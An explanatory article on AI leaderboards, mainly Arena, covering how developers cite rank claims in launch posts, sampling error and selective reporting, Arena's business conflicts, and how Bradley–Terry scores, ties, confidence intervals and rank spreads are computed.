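# Leaderboard Rankings in AI Marketing and How Much They Mean

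## What a leaderboard rank is

An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, by score. Someone other than the models' developers usually keeps the table, so a high rank makes good advertising. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it wrote in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* that the model "tops the LMArena Leaderboard with a breakthrough score of 1501 Elo". This is a rank claim, a public statement that a model holds a certain place on a leaderboard. LMArena, now called Arena, is the largest public leaderboard based on visitors' votes, and Elo is a rating system from chess.

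The claim shows only that Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score on one website at the time. Visitors to the site compared pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them, and a statistical procedure turned their choices into one score per model. The claim leaves out how far behind second place was, how certain the order was, and what the visitors had asked about. Most readers would conclude from it that Gemini 3 Pro was the best AI model available, and the word "breakthrough" suggests that it won by a clear margin. Fortune (2025) likewise described the score as "topping virtually every other LLM" (a large language model, the kind of AI that writes text). On the text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published a year later, on 22 November, Gemini 3 Pro ranked 24th.

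### Votes, tests and experts

Arena is a vote-based board, meaning it ranks models by which of two answers people prefer. A visitor types a question or request, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The models' names appear only after the vote, according to Arena's *How It Works*. People can also compare models whose names they can see, but Arena's *FAQ* says those votes do not count towards the ranking, which keeps brand loyalty mostly out of it. Arena converts the votes that count into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that estimates each competitor's strength from wins and losses.

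Anyone can vote on Arena, which considers this a strength and says that good evaluations reflect "real-world diversity and lived experience, not just expert opinion". But open voting means the board can measure only which answers people preferred on the questions they happened to bring. Someone who asks about a drug interaction may well vote for the clearer answer when the other one is correct. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the Arena boards by the Chinese technology site IT之家, warns that the rankings reflect users' subjective preferences and are not a test of absolute ability.

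The text leaderboard of 22 November 2026 covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. Under the listing rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model needs at least 1,000 votes and must be publicly available or, in some cases, about to become so. A model can therefore rank first even if a developer has a stronger one that it keeps in-house.

A test-based board ranks models by average score instead of by votes. Every model attempts the same set of tasks, and a program marks the results. SWE-bench Verified is a well-known example. *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes it as a test of agentic coding, in which a model works through a programming job in many steps instead of writing a single reply. Researchers at Princeton University built the original SWE-bench from real problem reports in open-source software,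 and OpenAI worked with its creators on the 500-task Verified version. A program marks each attempt by running software tests on the repaired code.

A coding score doesn't depend on anyone's taste, but it still depends on more than the model. Google got its result for Gemini 2.5 Pro using what it called a "custom agent setup" and did not give the details. An agent setup is the software that feeds the model its task, runs its commands and returns the results, so a model's rank on a coding leaderboard partly reflects that software.

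Some test-based boards combine several tests into one number, as the firm Artificial Analysis does with nine evaluations in its Intelligence Index. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Google's model took first place in October with a score of 59. It had the top score in four of the nine evaluations. It came second on the firm's separate index for coding agents, with 59 against 62 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Most people could not yet use the model because Google was still rolling it out to selected users.

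On an expert board, people qualified in the subject supply the tasks or the judgements. Scale AI, which began as a data-labelling company, runs a family of these boards through its Safety, Evaluations, and Alignment Lab (SEAL). *LMArena*, Zhang's (2026) company profile for the investment firm Contrary, describes SEAL as an expert-driven service for governments and businesses, with a focus on safety, national security and how well models withstand deliberate attack. A casual visitor's preference is worth little on those subjects. Qualified people are scarce and expensive, however, so an expert board will tend to rest on fewer judgements. An outside evaluator can also have an interest in the results. Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025. Expert boards overlap with test-based boards, since experts also write the questions for some tests that a program then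 marks.

A model's rank on one leaderboard is a poor guide to its rank on another. The Chinese technology site DoNews headlined its article on Arena's November update with Gemini 4 models taking the top three places on the text board (杨, 2026, *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*). The article also noted that Gemini 4 Carbon, first on the text board, was only fourth on the AgentArena Index, which ranks models on carrying out tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led that index.

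### Arena's history

Arena started as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, run by a group called LMSYS. LMSYS (2024) dates the launch to May 2023, though the first votes came in from 24 April. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) published the first ranking on 3 May, in *Chatbot Arena*. It covered nine models and about 4,700 votes, and first place went to Vicuna-13B, which LMSYS had built. The voting was blind, and the table did not yet include the big commercial models. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues used votes because many requests to a chatbot have no single right answer, and it is very hard to write a program that marks the replies. In the project's later paper, also called *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) added that an evaluation should draw on fresh questions from real users.

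The leaderboard moved to its own site, lmarena.ai, in September 2024 (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). Its founders turned it into a company in April 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. LMArena promised at the time that the leaderboard would "never be biased towards (or against) any provider", and admitted that it had not fully worked out a business model. The company now sells evaluations to businesses, including the developers whose models it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these sales were bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year by June 2026. When the company took its current name, Arena, it said in a post that it had outgrown the "LM". The encyclopedia entry *Arena (AI platform)* dates that post to 28 January 2026.

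### Sampling error

Votes and test results are samples, so they are subject to chance. If two models are equally good, each vote between them is a coin flip, and 100 votes will probably not split 50–50. They might split 54–46, and a leaderboard would then rank one model above the other by chance alone. This difference between a sample's result and the true value is called sampling error.

The standard error is the typical size of the difference between a model's measured share of the votes and its true share. For a share near one half, it equals 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of votes, or 5 percentage points for 100 votes. The measured share falls within two standard errors of the true share about 95% of the time, so two equal models will usually split 100 votes somewhere between 40–60 and 60–40.

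In practice, nobody knows the true share of people who prefer a model, so it has to be estimated from the votes. Say model A wins 55 votes out of 100. Going two standard errors either way gives a range from 45% to 65%. This is a 95% confidence interval, meaning that the method used to calculate it would capture the true value in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the poll. The interval includes 50%, so these votes do not settle which model people prefer. If A wins the same share of 1,000 votes, the standard error shrinks to 1.6 points and the interval runs from about 52% to 58%. That range excludes 50%, so A's lead is probably real. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes four times as many votes.

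Arena publishes intervals of this kind next to its scores. In a snapshot from November 2026, it gave the top model 1526±10 from 4,273 votes and the runner-up 1522±5 from 20,779. The leader's true score could plausibly lie between 1516 and 1536 and the runner-up's between 1517 and 1527, so the order of the two is uncertain. On another Arena board, what looks like the same leading model had 1564±25 from 605 votes. With a seventh of the votes, the margin was two and a half times as wide, close to what the square root of the vote count predicts. IT之家 tells its readers to treat any gap within the margin of error as a tie. Google's sentence about Gemini 3 Pro gave the score without a margin.

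Fixed tests also have sampling error if their tasks represent a larger set of similar tasks. A model that solves 70% of 500 tasks has a 95% confidence interval of about 4 percentage points either way.

All of this concerns only luck. If Arena voters ask for different things than, say, hospital staff would, then nine million votes will give a very precise estimate of something other than how well the models would serve the hospital.

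Comparing more models produces more false differences by chance. A test at the 95% level wrongly finds a difference between two equal models one time in 20. Ten equal models make 45 pairs, so the test would find more than two false differences on average. A board with 427 models has 90,951 pairs. Most of those comparisons are easy, since a good model from 2026 beats a weak one from 2023, but the scores are close together near the top, where the rank claims come from.

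A fair coin flipped 100 times comes up heads 60 times or more only about 3% of the time. But if 100 fair coins are flipped 100 times each, there is a 94% chance that at least one will come up heads that often. Someone who saw only that coin's results might think it was loaded. Similarly, a leaderboard puts the model with the highest score at the top, and the announcement shows the public only that model. Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons, and they usually require stronger evidence for each difference as the number of comparisons grows.

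### Score, gap and rank

A score is the number a leaderboard assigns to a model, and a gap is the difference between two scores. A rank is a model's position when the list is sorted by score. Ranks don't show the size of the gaps, so the models in first and second place may have nearly equal scores or very different ones.

Models ranked first on Arena have led by very different margins. Vicuna-13B led the original table of Zheng and colleagues by 87 points. In spring 2025, *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5* reported a 31-point lead for Google's new model. Gemini 4 Carbon led the text board of 22 November 2026 by 7 points, and by 1 point when Arena (2026) restricted that board to software and IT services. The last column below uses the standard chess formula to convert each lead into the number of votes out of 100 that the leader should win against the runner-up, ignoring ties.

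| Board | In first place | Lead over second | Expected wins in 100 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, May 2023 | Vicuna-13B | 87 points | 62 |
| Chatbot Arena, spring 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental | 31 points | 54 |
| Arena text board, November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 7 points | 51 |
| The same, software and IT services only | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 point | 50 |

The calculation behind the scores changed over those years, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, a company could make the same announcement about any row, even though a regular user might notice a lead of 87 points and nobody could notice a lead of 1 point.

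The gaps between ranks are just as uneven further down. On the November text board, second and third place were 8 points apart, while sixth and tenth were only 3 points apart, so a model that fell four places from sixth would have had almost the same score.

A rank also depends on which other models are in the table. Gemini 3 Pro could have fallen from 1st to 24th without getting any worse, because better models arrived. Scores are more stable but can still change, because Arena estimates them from contests between models and keeps adding votes. Gemini 3 Pro launched with a score of 1,501. By November 2026 it was in 24th place with a score of at most 1,493, which was the score of the model in 15th.

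Zheng and colleagues wanted the system to produce a single order of all the models and to show, for any two of them, which ranks higher "or whether they are tied". Ties tend to get lost in a numbered list. DoNews's story that Google swept the top three depended on Gemini 4 Neon being third and Meta's Muse Wonder fourth, although both scored 1,512.

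## How developers use rankings in announcements

AI developers often cite high Arena rankings in press releases, in Zhang's words, "as third-party validation of model quality". Nine launch posts from June 2025 to September 2026 provide examples. They come from only three developers and all contain a rank claim, so they can't show how common such claims are.

Google claimed first place on two Arena boards for an upgraded Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, and again that November for Gemini 3 Pro. In *Gemma 4*, the launch post for a family of models that anyone can download, it claimed third place among open models. Elon Musk's xAI claimed first and second place in *Grok 4.1* (2025). Microsoft AI, which builds Microsoft's own models, often puts the place in the headline, as in *MAI-Image-2.5 launches at No. 3 on Arena* (2026), *MAI Image 2.5 launches at No. 2 for image editing on Arena* and *MAI-Image-2.6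 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026). The headlines of its other two posts, *Introducing MAI Image 2* and *Pushing the quality-cost frontier with MAI Image 2.6*, don't include a place.

| Date | Model | Arena board | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, upgraded preview | Text | First with 1470, up 24 points |
| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, upgraded preview | Web development | First with 1443, up 35 points |
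| November 2025 | Grok 4.1, thinking | Text | First with 1483, 31 points above the best rival |
| November 2025 | Grok 4.1, non-thinking | Text | Second with 1465 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Text | First with 1501 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Web development | First with 1487 |
| March 2026 | MAI-Image-2 | Text-to-image | Third "model family" |
| April 2026 | Gemma 4 | Text | Third open model; a smaller version sixth |
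| May 2026 | MAI-Image-2.5 | Text-to-image | Third |
| About a week later | MAI-Image-2.5 | Image editing | Second |
| August 2026 | MAI-Image-2.6 | Text-to-image | Second, up 79 points |
| September 2026 | MAI-Image-2.6 | Text-to-image and image editing | Second on both |

Google and xAI didn't give the number of votes or a confidence interval in any of their four posts. They also didn't mention whether a lead might be a statistical tie, which means that readers can't tell from the votes which of two models is ahead.

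xAI gave the most detail. It named the board and gave separate scores for the model's two settings, one of which reasons at length before it answers. The settings were 18 points apart, so a place on Arena belongs to a model in a particular setting. xAI measured its 31-point margin against the best model from another company, since its own model was in second place.

The technology site VentureBeat reported that Gemini 3 Pro's leaderboard score of 1501 was preliminary and came from votes cast before the model's release. Google left this out of its announcement.

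### Choosing the board and the day

Arena runs separate leaderboards for text, code, search, images, video and documents, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Several of these are divided into categories, so a developer can choose its best ranking from many and announce that one.

On 16 July 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, took first place on Arena's board for front-end code, the code for the part of a website that people see and click on. Notebookcheck gave its score as 1,679, against 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 1,618 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to the news digest 0dev, K3 was 11th overall and 8th in coding. An announcement could accurately have cited either its first place in front-end code or its overall rank, but the two give very different impressions of the model.

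Microsoft announced MAI-Image-2.5 twice in about a week, first with a headline about its third place in image generation, then with one about its second place in image editing. The change had some justification, since Microsoft was also offering the model to developers as an editing tool, but someone who saw only the headlines might think the model had climbed a place. For MAI-Image-2.6, Microsoft AI later reported four rankings from two platforms. The model was second on both Arena boards, while on Artificial Analysis it was second for text-to-image and first for image editing. Reporting all four is fairer than reporting only the first place, because readers can see that the model usually came second.

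A ranking claim can also become outdated within hours. On 17 November 2025, xAI announced that Grok 4.1 "holds the #1 overall position". Gemini 3 Pro took first place a few hours later, VentureBeat reported. Anyone who reads xAI's post months later needs to check its date.

First place changed hands quickly in autumn 2026 too. According to 杨, Claude Opus 5.5 took first place on the text board on 27 September with 1509 points, and Gemini 4 Argon passed it four days later with 1525. Anthropic could truthfully have announced a first place on any of those four days. Gemini 4 Carbon then took the lead on 29 October with 1528. K3's lead on the front-end board didn't last either. IT之家 reported that by mid-November the highest-ranked Chinese model there was Kimi K3.1 Pro, in 12th place, so K3 must have been lower.

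A developer can avoid this problem by saying how long a model stayed on top. Google did so when it wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro had topped Arena "for over six months". A lead that long is better evidence than ranking first on a single day, but Google updated Gemini 2.5 Pro during those months, so the record covers several versions of the model.

### First places by luck

With enough categories, a developer can expect to rank first in at least one even if its model is no better than its rivals. Suppose five equally good models compete in ten categories, and chance alone decides the winner of each independently. Each model then has about an 89% chance of coming first in at least one category.

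If five models are equally good and the winner of each of ten categories is decided independently by chance, a given model has a 4 in 5 chance of missing first place in any one category. The chance that it misses in all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so it has about an 89% chance of coming first in at least one. There is also a 52% chance that every model wins at least one category, in which case all five developers could truthfully announce a first place.

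Real categories overlap, which lowers the chance of a first place below 89%. A vote on a programming question can count towards both the overall ranking and the coding category, so a lucky or unlucky run of votes moves a model in the same direction in both. If all ten categories used the same votes, there would be only one contest, and the chance of a first place would be 20%. If the ten overlapped enough to amount to about four independent categories, the chance would be 1 − 0.8^4, or 59%.

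Overlap makes first places more likely to go to the same model, so one developer might have six to announce and another none, even though the average is still two per model.

This applies only to models that are close in quality. Luck probably doesn't explain K3's 48-point lead, and it won't put a much weaker model in first place. But leads at the top of the text board are often only a few points. Developers can also choose between boards, settings and days, so they probably have more than ten chances to get lucky.

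### Smaller fields, missing gaps and "jumps"

A developer can also claim a higher rank by counting only some of its competitors. Google called the larger Gemma 4 model the "#3 open model in the world", which ranks it only among models that anyone can download. That is the right comparison for people who want to run a model on their own computers. The post doesn't give the model's rank among all models, and its text doesn't include a score. Google dated the accompanying chart 1 April, so readers can tell which version of the leaderboard it used.

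In March 2026, Microsoft AI announced MAI-Image-2 as the "#3 model family", a ranking that counts developers instead of models, and said this put the company among the top three text-to-image labs. The model itself ranked fifth, according to MEXC's *Microsoft Debuts MAI-Image-2* (2026). Both rankings can be correct if two other developers held the first four places between them.

Ranking by developer rather than by model is partly justified, because a company that lists many versions of a model can fill the top of a board. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic had five of the top eight places on the text board, Google had two and Meta had one. A ninth-place model from any other company would have made that company fourth among developers. But customers choose a model, and eight models would still have ranked above that company's.

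A rank also doesn't show how far apart the models scored. In August, Microsoft AI headlined its second place with the words "ahead of Google, Meta and xAI", leaving out OpenAI, whose model was first. 0dev's *Microsoft AI's MAI-Image-2.6 Reaches #2 on Text-to-Image Arena Leaderboard* gives the model's score as 1,336. That was 45 points behind OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and 20 points ahead of the third-place model, from xAI.

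Some developers announce a gain in points, which can sound larger than it is. In June 2025 Google said the new Gemini 2.5 Pro had made a "24-point Elo score jump". By the standard chess formula, the new version should win about 53 of every 100 votes against the old one. The gain may well have been real, but few users would have noticed it in a handful of conversations. The technology site The Decoder titled its article *Google rolls out modest improvements to Gemini 2.5 Pro*, which is a better description than "jump". Microsoft's image model gained more, 79 points between two versions, which is equivalent to about 61 votes in 100.

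### How platforms and the press repeat claims

Reporters often drop the qualifications developers include. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s MAI-Image-2 enters the top three AI image generators in the world* (2026) reported that the model had "debuted at number three" on Arena. Microsoft had claimed third place only for its family of models. Readers would have thought that two models ranked above MAI-Image-2, but four did.

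Other articles mention the uncertainty, but not in the headline. In mid-November, IT之家 ran a headline saying that Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place in a strong debut, but the article described Carbon and Argon as tied for first, 4 points apart.

VentureBeat was more careful about Gemini 3 Pro, noting that its Arena score covered only text and didn't necessarily make it the best model in the world at everything. But in its article on Grok 4.1, VentureBeat called the same score "incredible".

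Leaderboard platforms also announce winners themselves. Artificial Analysis published its article on the "new #1" on 28 October 2026, the same day as Google's launch post, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). The firm disclosed the model's weaker results, but not in the headline. On AA-Briefcase, its test of office-style work, Carbon scored 1609, behind Kimi K3.1 Pro (1678), Meta's Muse Wonder (1659) and xAI's Grok 4.7 (1638).

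Like the developer, a leaderboard platform gains attention when a different model takes first place, so it has a reason to open its own announcements with that news. Readers may take the platform's announcement as a second opinion, even though it is based on the same measurement as the developer's.

### What a high place brings a developer

Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, argue that labs that beat the previous best result get "praise, recognition, downloads, citations, and public and institutional trust". They call benchmarks, the standard tests behind many leaderboards, an important marketing tool. In their view, the rewards increasingly go to rich companies because competitive AI systems cost so much to build. They add that developers haven't cut back on using benchmarks to promote their models, even though the tests' flaws are widely known.

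Zhang sees Arena as more of an opportunity for small developers, because being ranked there lets them show how they compare with much richer rivals and gets them noticed.

Ji and Pedone opened *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* with the model's first place for front-end code, which they took as a hint that China might be catching up with the United States faster than expected. One category on one website is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) also reported the broader text ranking, in which K3 tied with GPT-5.6 Sol.

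It is hard to know how much of K3's coverage was due to its Arena ranking. The model was also one of the largest available for download, and Moonshot charged much less for it than American companies charged for their premium models. But the ranking gave reporters a simple result to cite alongside those facts.

Developers also use Arena rankings internally, testing unreleased versions of a model to decide which one to launch. Zhang writes that this lowers the risk of an expensive mistake. It also lets developers pick the version that will rank best. Meta was criticized in 2025 when the Llama 4 Maverick model on Arena turned out to differ from the one it had released.

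### What Arena earns from the developers it ranks

Arena runs a free public site and released its first paid product in September 2025. Customers pay for evaluations based on the number of comparisons, votes and prompts they use, so Arena earns more when developers test more. Sacra estimates that annualized sales reached $30 million within four months and had more than tripled by June 2026. It infers from this fast growth that a few AI labs and large businesses provided much of the early revenue.

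Investors have put in $250 million. They valued the company at $600 million in May 2025 and at $1.7 billion in January 2026.

Arena has a conflict of interest because it ranks its own customers. It can sell a developer tests that help the developer choose a version of a model, and then rank that version publicly. Zhang warns that the need for revenue could push Arena to favour large customers. Sacra warns that even the appearance of influence could damage public trust. Neither reports a case where a payment changed a rank.

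Arena's sales benefit when a 4-point lead counts as a victory, whichever company holds it. If a first place makes news, developers have more reason to want one and to pay for testing before a launch. Sacra notes that labs tend to buy evaluations around new releases.

The argument for trusting Arena is that bias would hurt its business. According to Sacra, Arena applies the same method to every public model, whether or not its developer is a customer. If developers came to think they could buy a place, the paid evaluations would lose their value too. This is a good reason to doubt that Arena would openly sell places, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would grant small favours, such as more test slots or quicker help, which outsiders would find hard to detect. Zhang reports that Arena has committed to publishing up to 20% of its preference data and keeps the rest for commercial use, which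 limits how much outsiders can check.

Arena defended its neutrality in spring 2025, after researchers at the AI company Cohere and several universities accused it of favouring big developers. According to The Decoder, Arena replied that any developer may submit models, that the rankings include only publicly released ones, and that its code and millions of user interactions are open to inspection. It said that it tried to meet all testing requests "within our capacity", and acknowledged that the support it gave could vary. 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reported that Arena accepted some criticisms and disputed some of the numbers.

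Arena wrote that reply, about whether big developers got better treatment, before it had a paid product, so it couldn't address what happens when those developers are also paying customers. Limited capacity is a bigger problem once some of the developers competing for it pay by volume.

### The case for citing outside rankings

Even with these problems, an outside ranking is usually better evidence than a test the developer ran itself. xAI's post on Grok 4.1 includes both kinds of evidence. The company reported that users preferred the new model to the old one 64.78% of the time in blind comparisons on its own services. xAI ran that test, chose the opponent and held the data. It also used public code to run an emotional intelligence test itself, and was still working with the test's creators to add the result to their leaderboard.

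xAI didn't choose the questions, the voters or the rival models on Arena. Zhang reports that about 75% of each day's prompts are new and that fewer than 1% overlap with any existing fixed test. A model therefore can't memorise the answers, though its developer can still train it to please Arena's voters in general.

An evaluator outside the company isn't always independent of it. OpenAI promoted its o3 model in December 2024 with a result on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Branford and Kraft recount that OpenAI had paid to create the test and that the two organisations had agreed not to disclose this until the model came out. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. Readers who took FrontierMath for an outside check could not have known this at the time.

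Buyers also need some kind of summary. Zhang counted more than 320,000 publicly available language-model services in September 2025, too many for anyone to try. Large companies can do some of their own testing. According to a 2024 Scale AI report cited by Zhang, 72% of businesses developing AI systems ran internal evaluations. A small firm or school may lack the staff and time for this, and without public rankings it would often have to rely on the developer's advertising.

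## How votes become a score and a rank

Suppose a visitor asks Arena to plan a week of vegetarian dinners. Two answers appear side by side, labeled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can keep talking to both models until one seems better, then votes and sees the models' names. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of rising standards among Arena's voters, lists the four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad.

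Arena calls such a contest a battle. Publicly available models usually have an equal chance of appearing in one, but the rules let Arena show new and leading models more often. At least one model in every battle must be publicly available.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes several filters that the vote must then pass. Arena removes conversations in which the visitor tries to find out which model is answering, for example by asking its name. These make up less than 4% of votes. It also keeps only some of the votes on prompts that are often repeated word for word, which removes about 10% of votes. Since September 2025 it has also dropped votes from people whose choices look arbitrary. If the vote on the dinner request passes these filters, it becomes one row in a table, with the two models and the result.

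### The Bradley–Terry model

Arena can't simply count wins, because a model that faced weak opponents would look better than one that faced strong opponents. The Bradley–Terry model deals with this by giving each competitor a strength. The chance that one beats another depends only on the difference between their strengths. If models A and B have strengths a and b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

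where e is about 2.718. Equal strengths give a chance of one half. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a survey of the method, also gives an equivalent form that is easier to picture. Each competitor has a positive number, and its chance of winning is its share of the two numbers added together, so a competitor with 3 beats a competitor with 1 three times out of four. The strengths in the formula above are the logarithms of those numbers.

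Nobody knows the strengths in advance. Arena looks for the strengths that would have made the votes it received most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. For each vote, let p be the chance of winning that the formula gives model A, and let y be 1 if A won and 0 if B won. A computer searches for the strengths that make the following sum, the log-likelihood, as large as possible:

sum over all votes of [ y × log p + (1 − y) × log(1 − p) ]

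Each win for A pulls A's strength up and B's down, and a surprising win pulls harder than an expected one.

With two models, if A wins 64 out of 100 votes, the best estimate of p is 64%. With three models, Arena can also use indirect comparisons. If A wins 64% of votes against B, and B wins 64% against C, the formula predicts that A will win 76% against C, even if voters have never compared A and C directly. Arena needs indirect comparisons because many of its 427 models were never on the site at the same time.

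Arena originally scored models with the Elo system used in chess. Elo processes games in order and moves points from the loser to the winner after each one, so recent games count for more. This suits human players, whose skill changes, but most AI models don't change after release, as the *Chatbot Arena* update of December 2023 pointed out when it announced the switch to Bradley–Terry. Arena also had the complete record of battles. Before the switch, it had averaged Elo scores over 1,000 random orderings of the votes to make them steadier. Bradley–Terry produced almost the same ranking, with better confidence intervals. The "1501 Elo" in Google's announcement of Gemini 3 Pro was therefore a Bradley–Terry score on an Elo-like scale.

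### Tied votes

The Bradley–Terry formula does not account for ties, so Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, setting y to 0.5 in the sum above.

Arena's older code did this indirectly, according to Clayton's *How I Sped Up the ChatBot Arena Ratings Calculations*, a programmer's account of rewriting it. The software library accepted only wins and losses, so the code copied every row of the table and marked each tie as a win for A in one copy and a win for B in the other. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same arithmetic as counting each win twice and each tie as one win plus one loss. Doubling everything leaves the best-fitting strengths unchanged.

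In Clayton's version, any vote that doesn't pick a winner counts as 0.5, so a "tie" between two excellent dinner plans has the same effect on the scores as a "both are bad" vote on two useless ones.

Arena counts a tie as half a win for each model, which brings their scores closer together than ignoring ties would. Suppose A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, loses 30 and ties 10. A gets 65 out of 100, which puts it 108 points ahead on Arena's scale. If Arena threw the ties away, A would have 60 wins out of 90 and a lead of 120 points.

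The effect shows up on a version of the text board that excludes tied votes. Arena gave the leading model a score of 1550±13 from 3,309 votes on that version, compared with 1526±10 from 4,273 votes on the main board, so about 23% of the model's votes were ties. The gap between first and tenth place was 36 points, compared with 29 on the main board. The top eight models stayed in the same order, but ninth place went to an Anthropic model instead of a Google one.

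A tie may not mean that two models are equally good. If someone asks for the capital of France, nearly every model will answer well, and the tie reflects the easy question. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) tested this on three sets of real battles, in which 30–40% of votes were draws. Rating systems that ignored the draws predicted results 1–3% more accurately than systems that updated on them. The gain is small, but it is a reason to doubt that a tie should count as half a win, especially since discarding a third of the data would normally make predictions worse.

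### The Arena score and what a gap means

The strengths are small numbers such as 0.3 or 1.2. Arena multiplies them by 400 and adds 1,000 to put them in the range of chess ratings. It calls this a "purely cosmetic transformation" but doesn't give the base of the logarithm. Huang and colleagues also write the score as 400 times the strength, next to a formula for the strength that uses e. Taken literally, this would make a 100-point gap correspond to a 56% win rate, compared with 64% on the usual chess scale.

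Arena's published code uses base 10. The blogger bryanyzhu (2024), in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system*, reproduces the function, whose settings are a scale of 400, a base of 10 and a starting rating of 1,000. Arena's launch post, *Chatbot Arena*, also specified a logistic curve with base 10. The chance of winning is therefore

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^−(gap / 400))

and a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. To get from the strengths in the first formula to this scale, one has to multiply by about 174, which is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10.

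That function belongs to Arena's older code, but the margins on the current board show that the scale hasn't changed. A model with 4,273 votes has a margin of about 1.5 percentage points on its share of the votes. With base e that would be about 24 Arena points, but with base 10 it comes to about 10, which matches the ±10 that Arena displays.

| Gap in Arena score | Expected share of votes | Share if the base were e |
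|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 50.3% | 50.1% |
| 7 points | 51.0% | 50.4% |
| 24 points | 53.4% | 51.5% |
| 100 points | 64.0% | 56.2% |

When the gap between two models is small, every 7 points adds about one percentage point to the leader's expected share of the votes, with a tie counted as half a vote for each model. If 24% of votes are ties, a 7-point lead like the one Gemini 4 Carbon had in November means about 39 wins, 37 losses and 24 ties in 100 votes.

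A score on its own means very little, because adding 50 points to every model would leave every predicted win rate the same. Arena therefore has to fix the scale, and Huang and colleagues report that it did so by setting one older model, Mixtral-8x7B, at 1,114. If that anchor still holds, a model with a score of 1,526 should get about 91% of the votes against Mixtral. Scores from different calculations can be compared only if they share an anchor. *Arena-Rank*, the documentation for LMArena's current code, includes sample output with Gemini 2.5 Pro in first place at 1,124 points, whereas Google had announced 1,470 for a preview of that model in June 2025. Most of the difference probably comes from a different zero point.

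### Confidence intervals and unequal sampling

Arena used to compute its confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing votes at random from the real ones, with repeats, to make a new set of the same size. The code that Clayton rewrote did this 100 times and calculated all the scores each time. Arena published each model's median score and took the interval from the spread of its 100 results.

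In July 2025 Arena replaced this with a formula that gives the interval directly. Arena reported that the two methods agreed closely and that the formula needed a fraction of the computing time. In the sample output, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a score of 1,124.1 with a variance of 10.85. The square root of the variance, 3.29, is the standard error, and 1.96 standard errors either side of the score gives a 95% interval from 1,117.6 to 1,130.5.

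The Bradley–Terry formula only approximates how people vote, and the interval has to allow for that. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang and colleagues chose a "sandwich" estimate of the variance, which remains valid in large samples even when the formula is wrong. The interval then covers the best-fitting strength, which is the value Arena would find with unlimited votes from the same source.

Arena must also account for some pairs of models being compared much more often than others. New models start with few votes, and retired models can't collect any more. If the Bradley–Terry formula were exactly right, this imbalance would affect only the width of the intervals, but when it isn't, how often each pair is compared also changes the scores.

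For example, say A gets 55% of votes against B and 75% against C, while B and C split their votes evenly. No three strengths can reproduce all of those results, so the computer finds the closest overall fit. If A and B meet 900 times and the other two pairs meet 100 times each, the result between A and B counts most in the fit, and A comes out 42 points ahead of B. If all three pairs meet equally often, A comes out 84 points ahead of B, even though the models and the voters are the same.

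Arena's solution is to weight each battle less the more often its pairing appears. In the example, each vote between A and B would count one ninth as much as a vote between A and C, and A's lead would be 84 points whichever pairs Arena had favoured. LMArena built this into Arena-Rank, the published code that runs its leaderboards. However, a few votes from a rare pairing can have a lot of influence, and Arena acknowledged in July 2025 that reweighting widened the intervals.

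### From scores to places

Arena's current leaderboard shows two kinds of rank. The first, raw rank, is a model's position by score. It has no ties, even when two models show the same score.

The second is the rank spread, which Arena defines on its help page as the range of possible ranks based on the confidence intervals. It has a best place and a worst place:

- Best place = 1 + the number of other models whose lowest plausible score is above this model's highest.
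- Worst place = 1 + the number of other models whose highest plausible score is at least as high as this model's lowest.

This rule reproduces the spreads that Arena showed for the top five models on a live board from November 2026, allowing for rounding. The leader's interval ran from 1,516 to 1,536. Two other models' intervals reached 1,516 or more, so the leader's worst place was third, and Arena displayed a spread of 1 to 3.

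Here is the calculation for four invented models:

| Model | Score | Interval | Raw rank | Rank spread | Place under the earlier rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 1520±6 | 1514–1526 | 1 | 1–2 | 1 |
| Birch | 1512±5 | 1507–1517 | 2 | 1–3 | 1 |
| Cedar | 1508±4 | 1504–1512 | 3 | 2–3 | 2 |
| Elm | 1498±5 | 1493–1503 | 4 | 4–4 | 4 |

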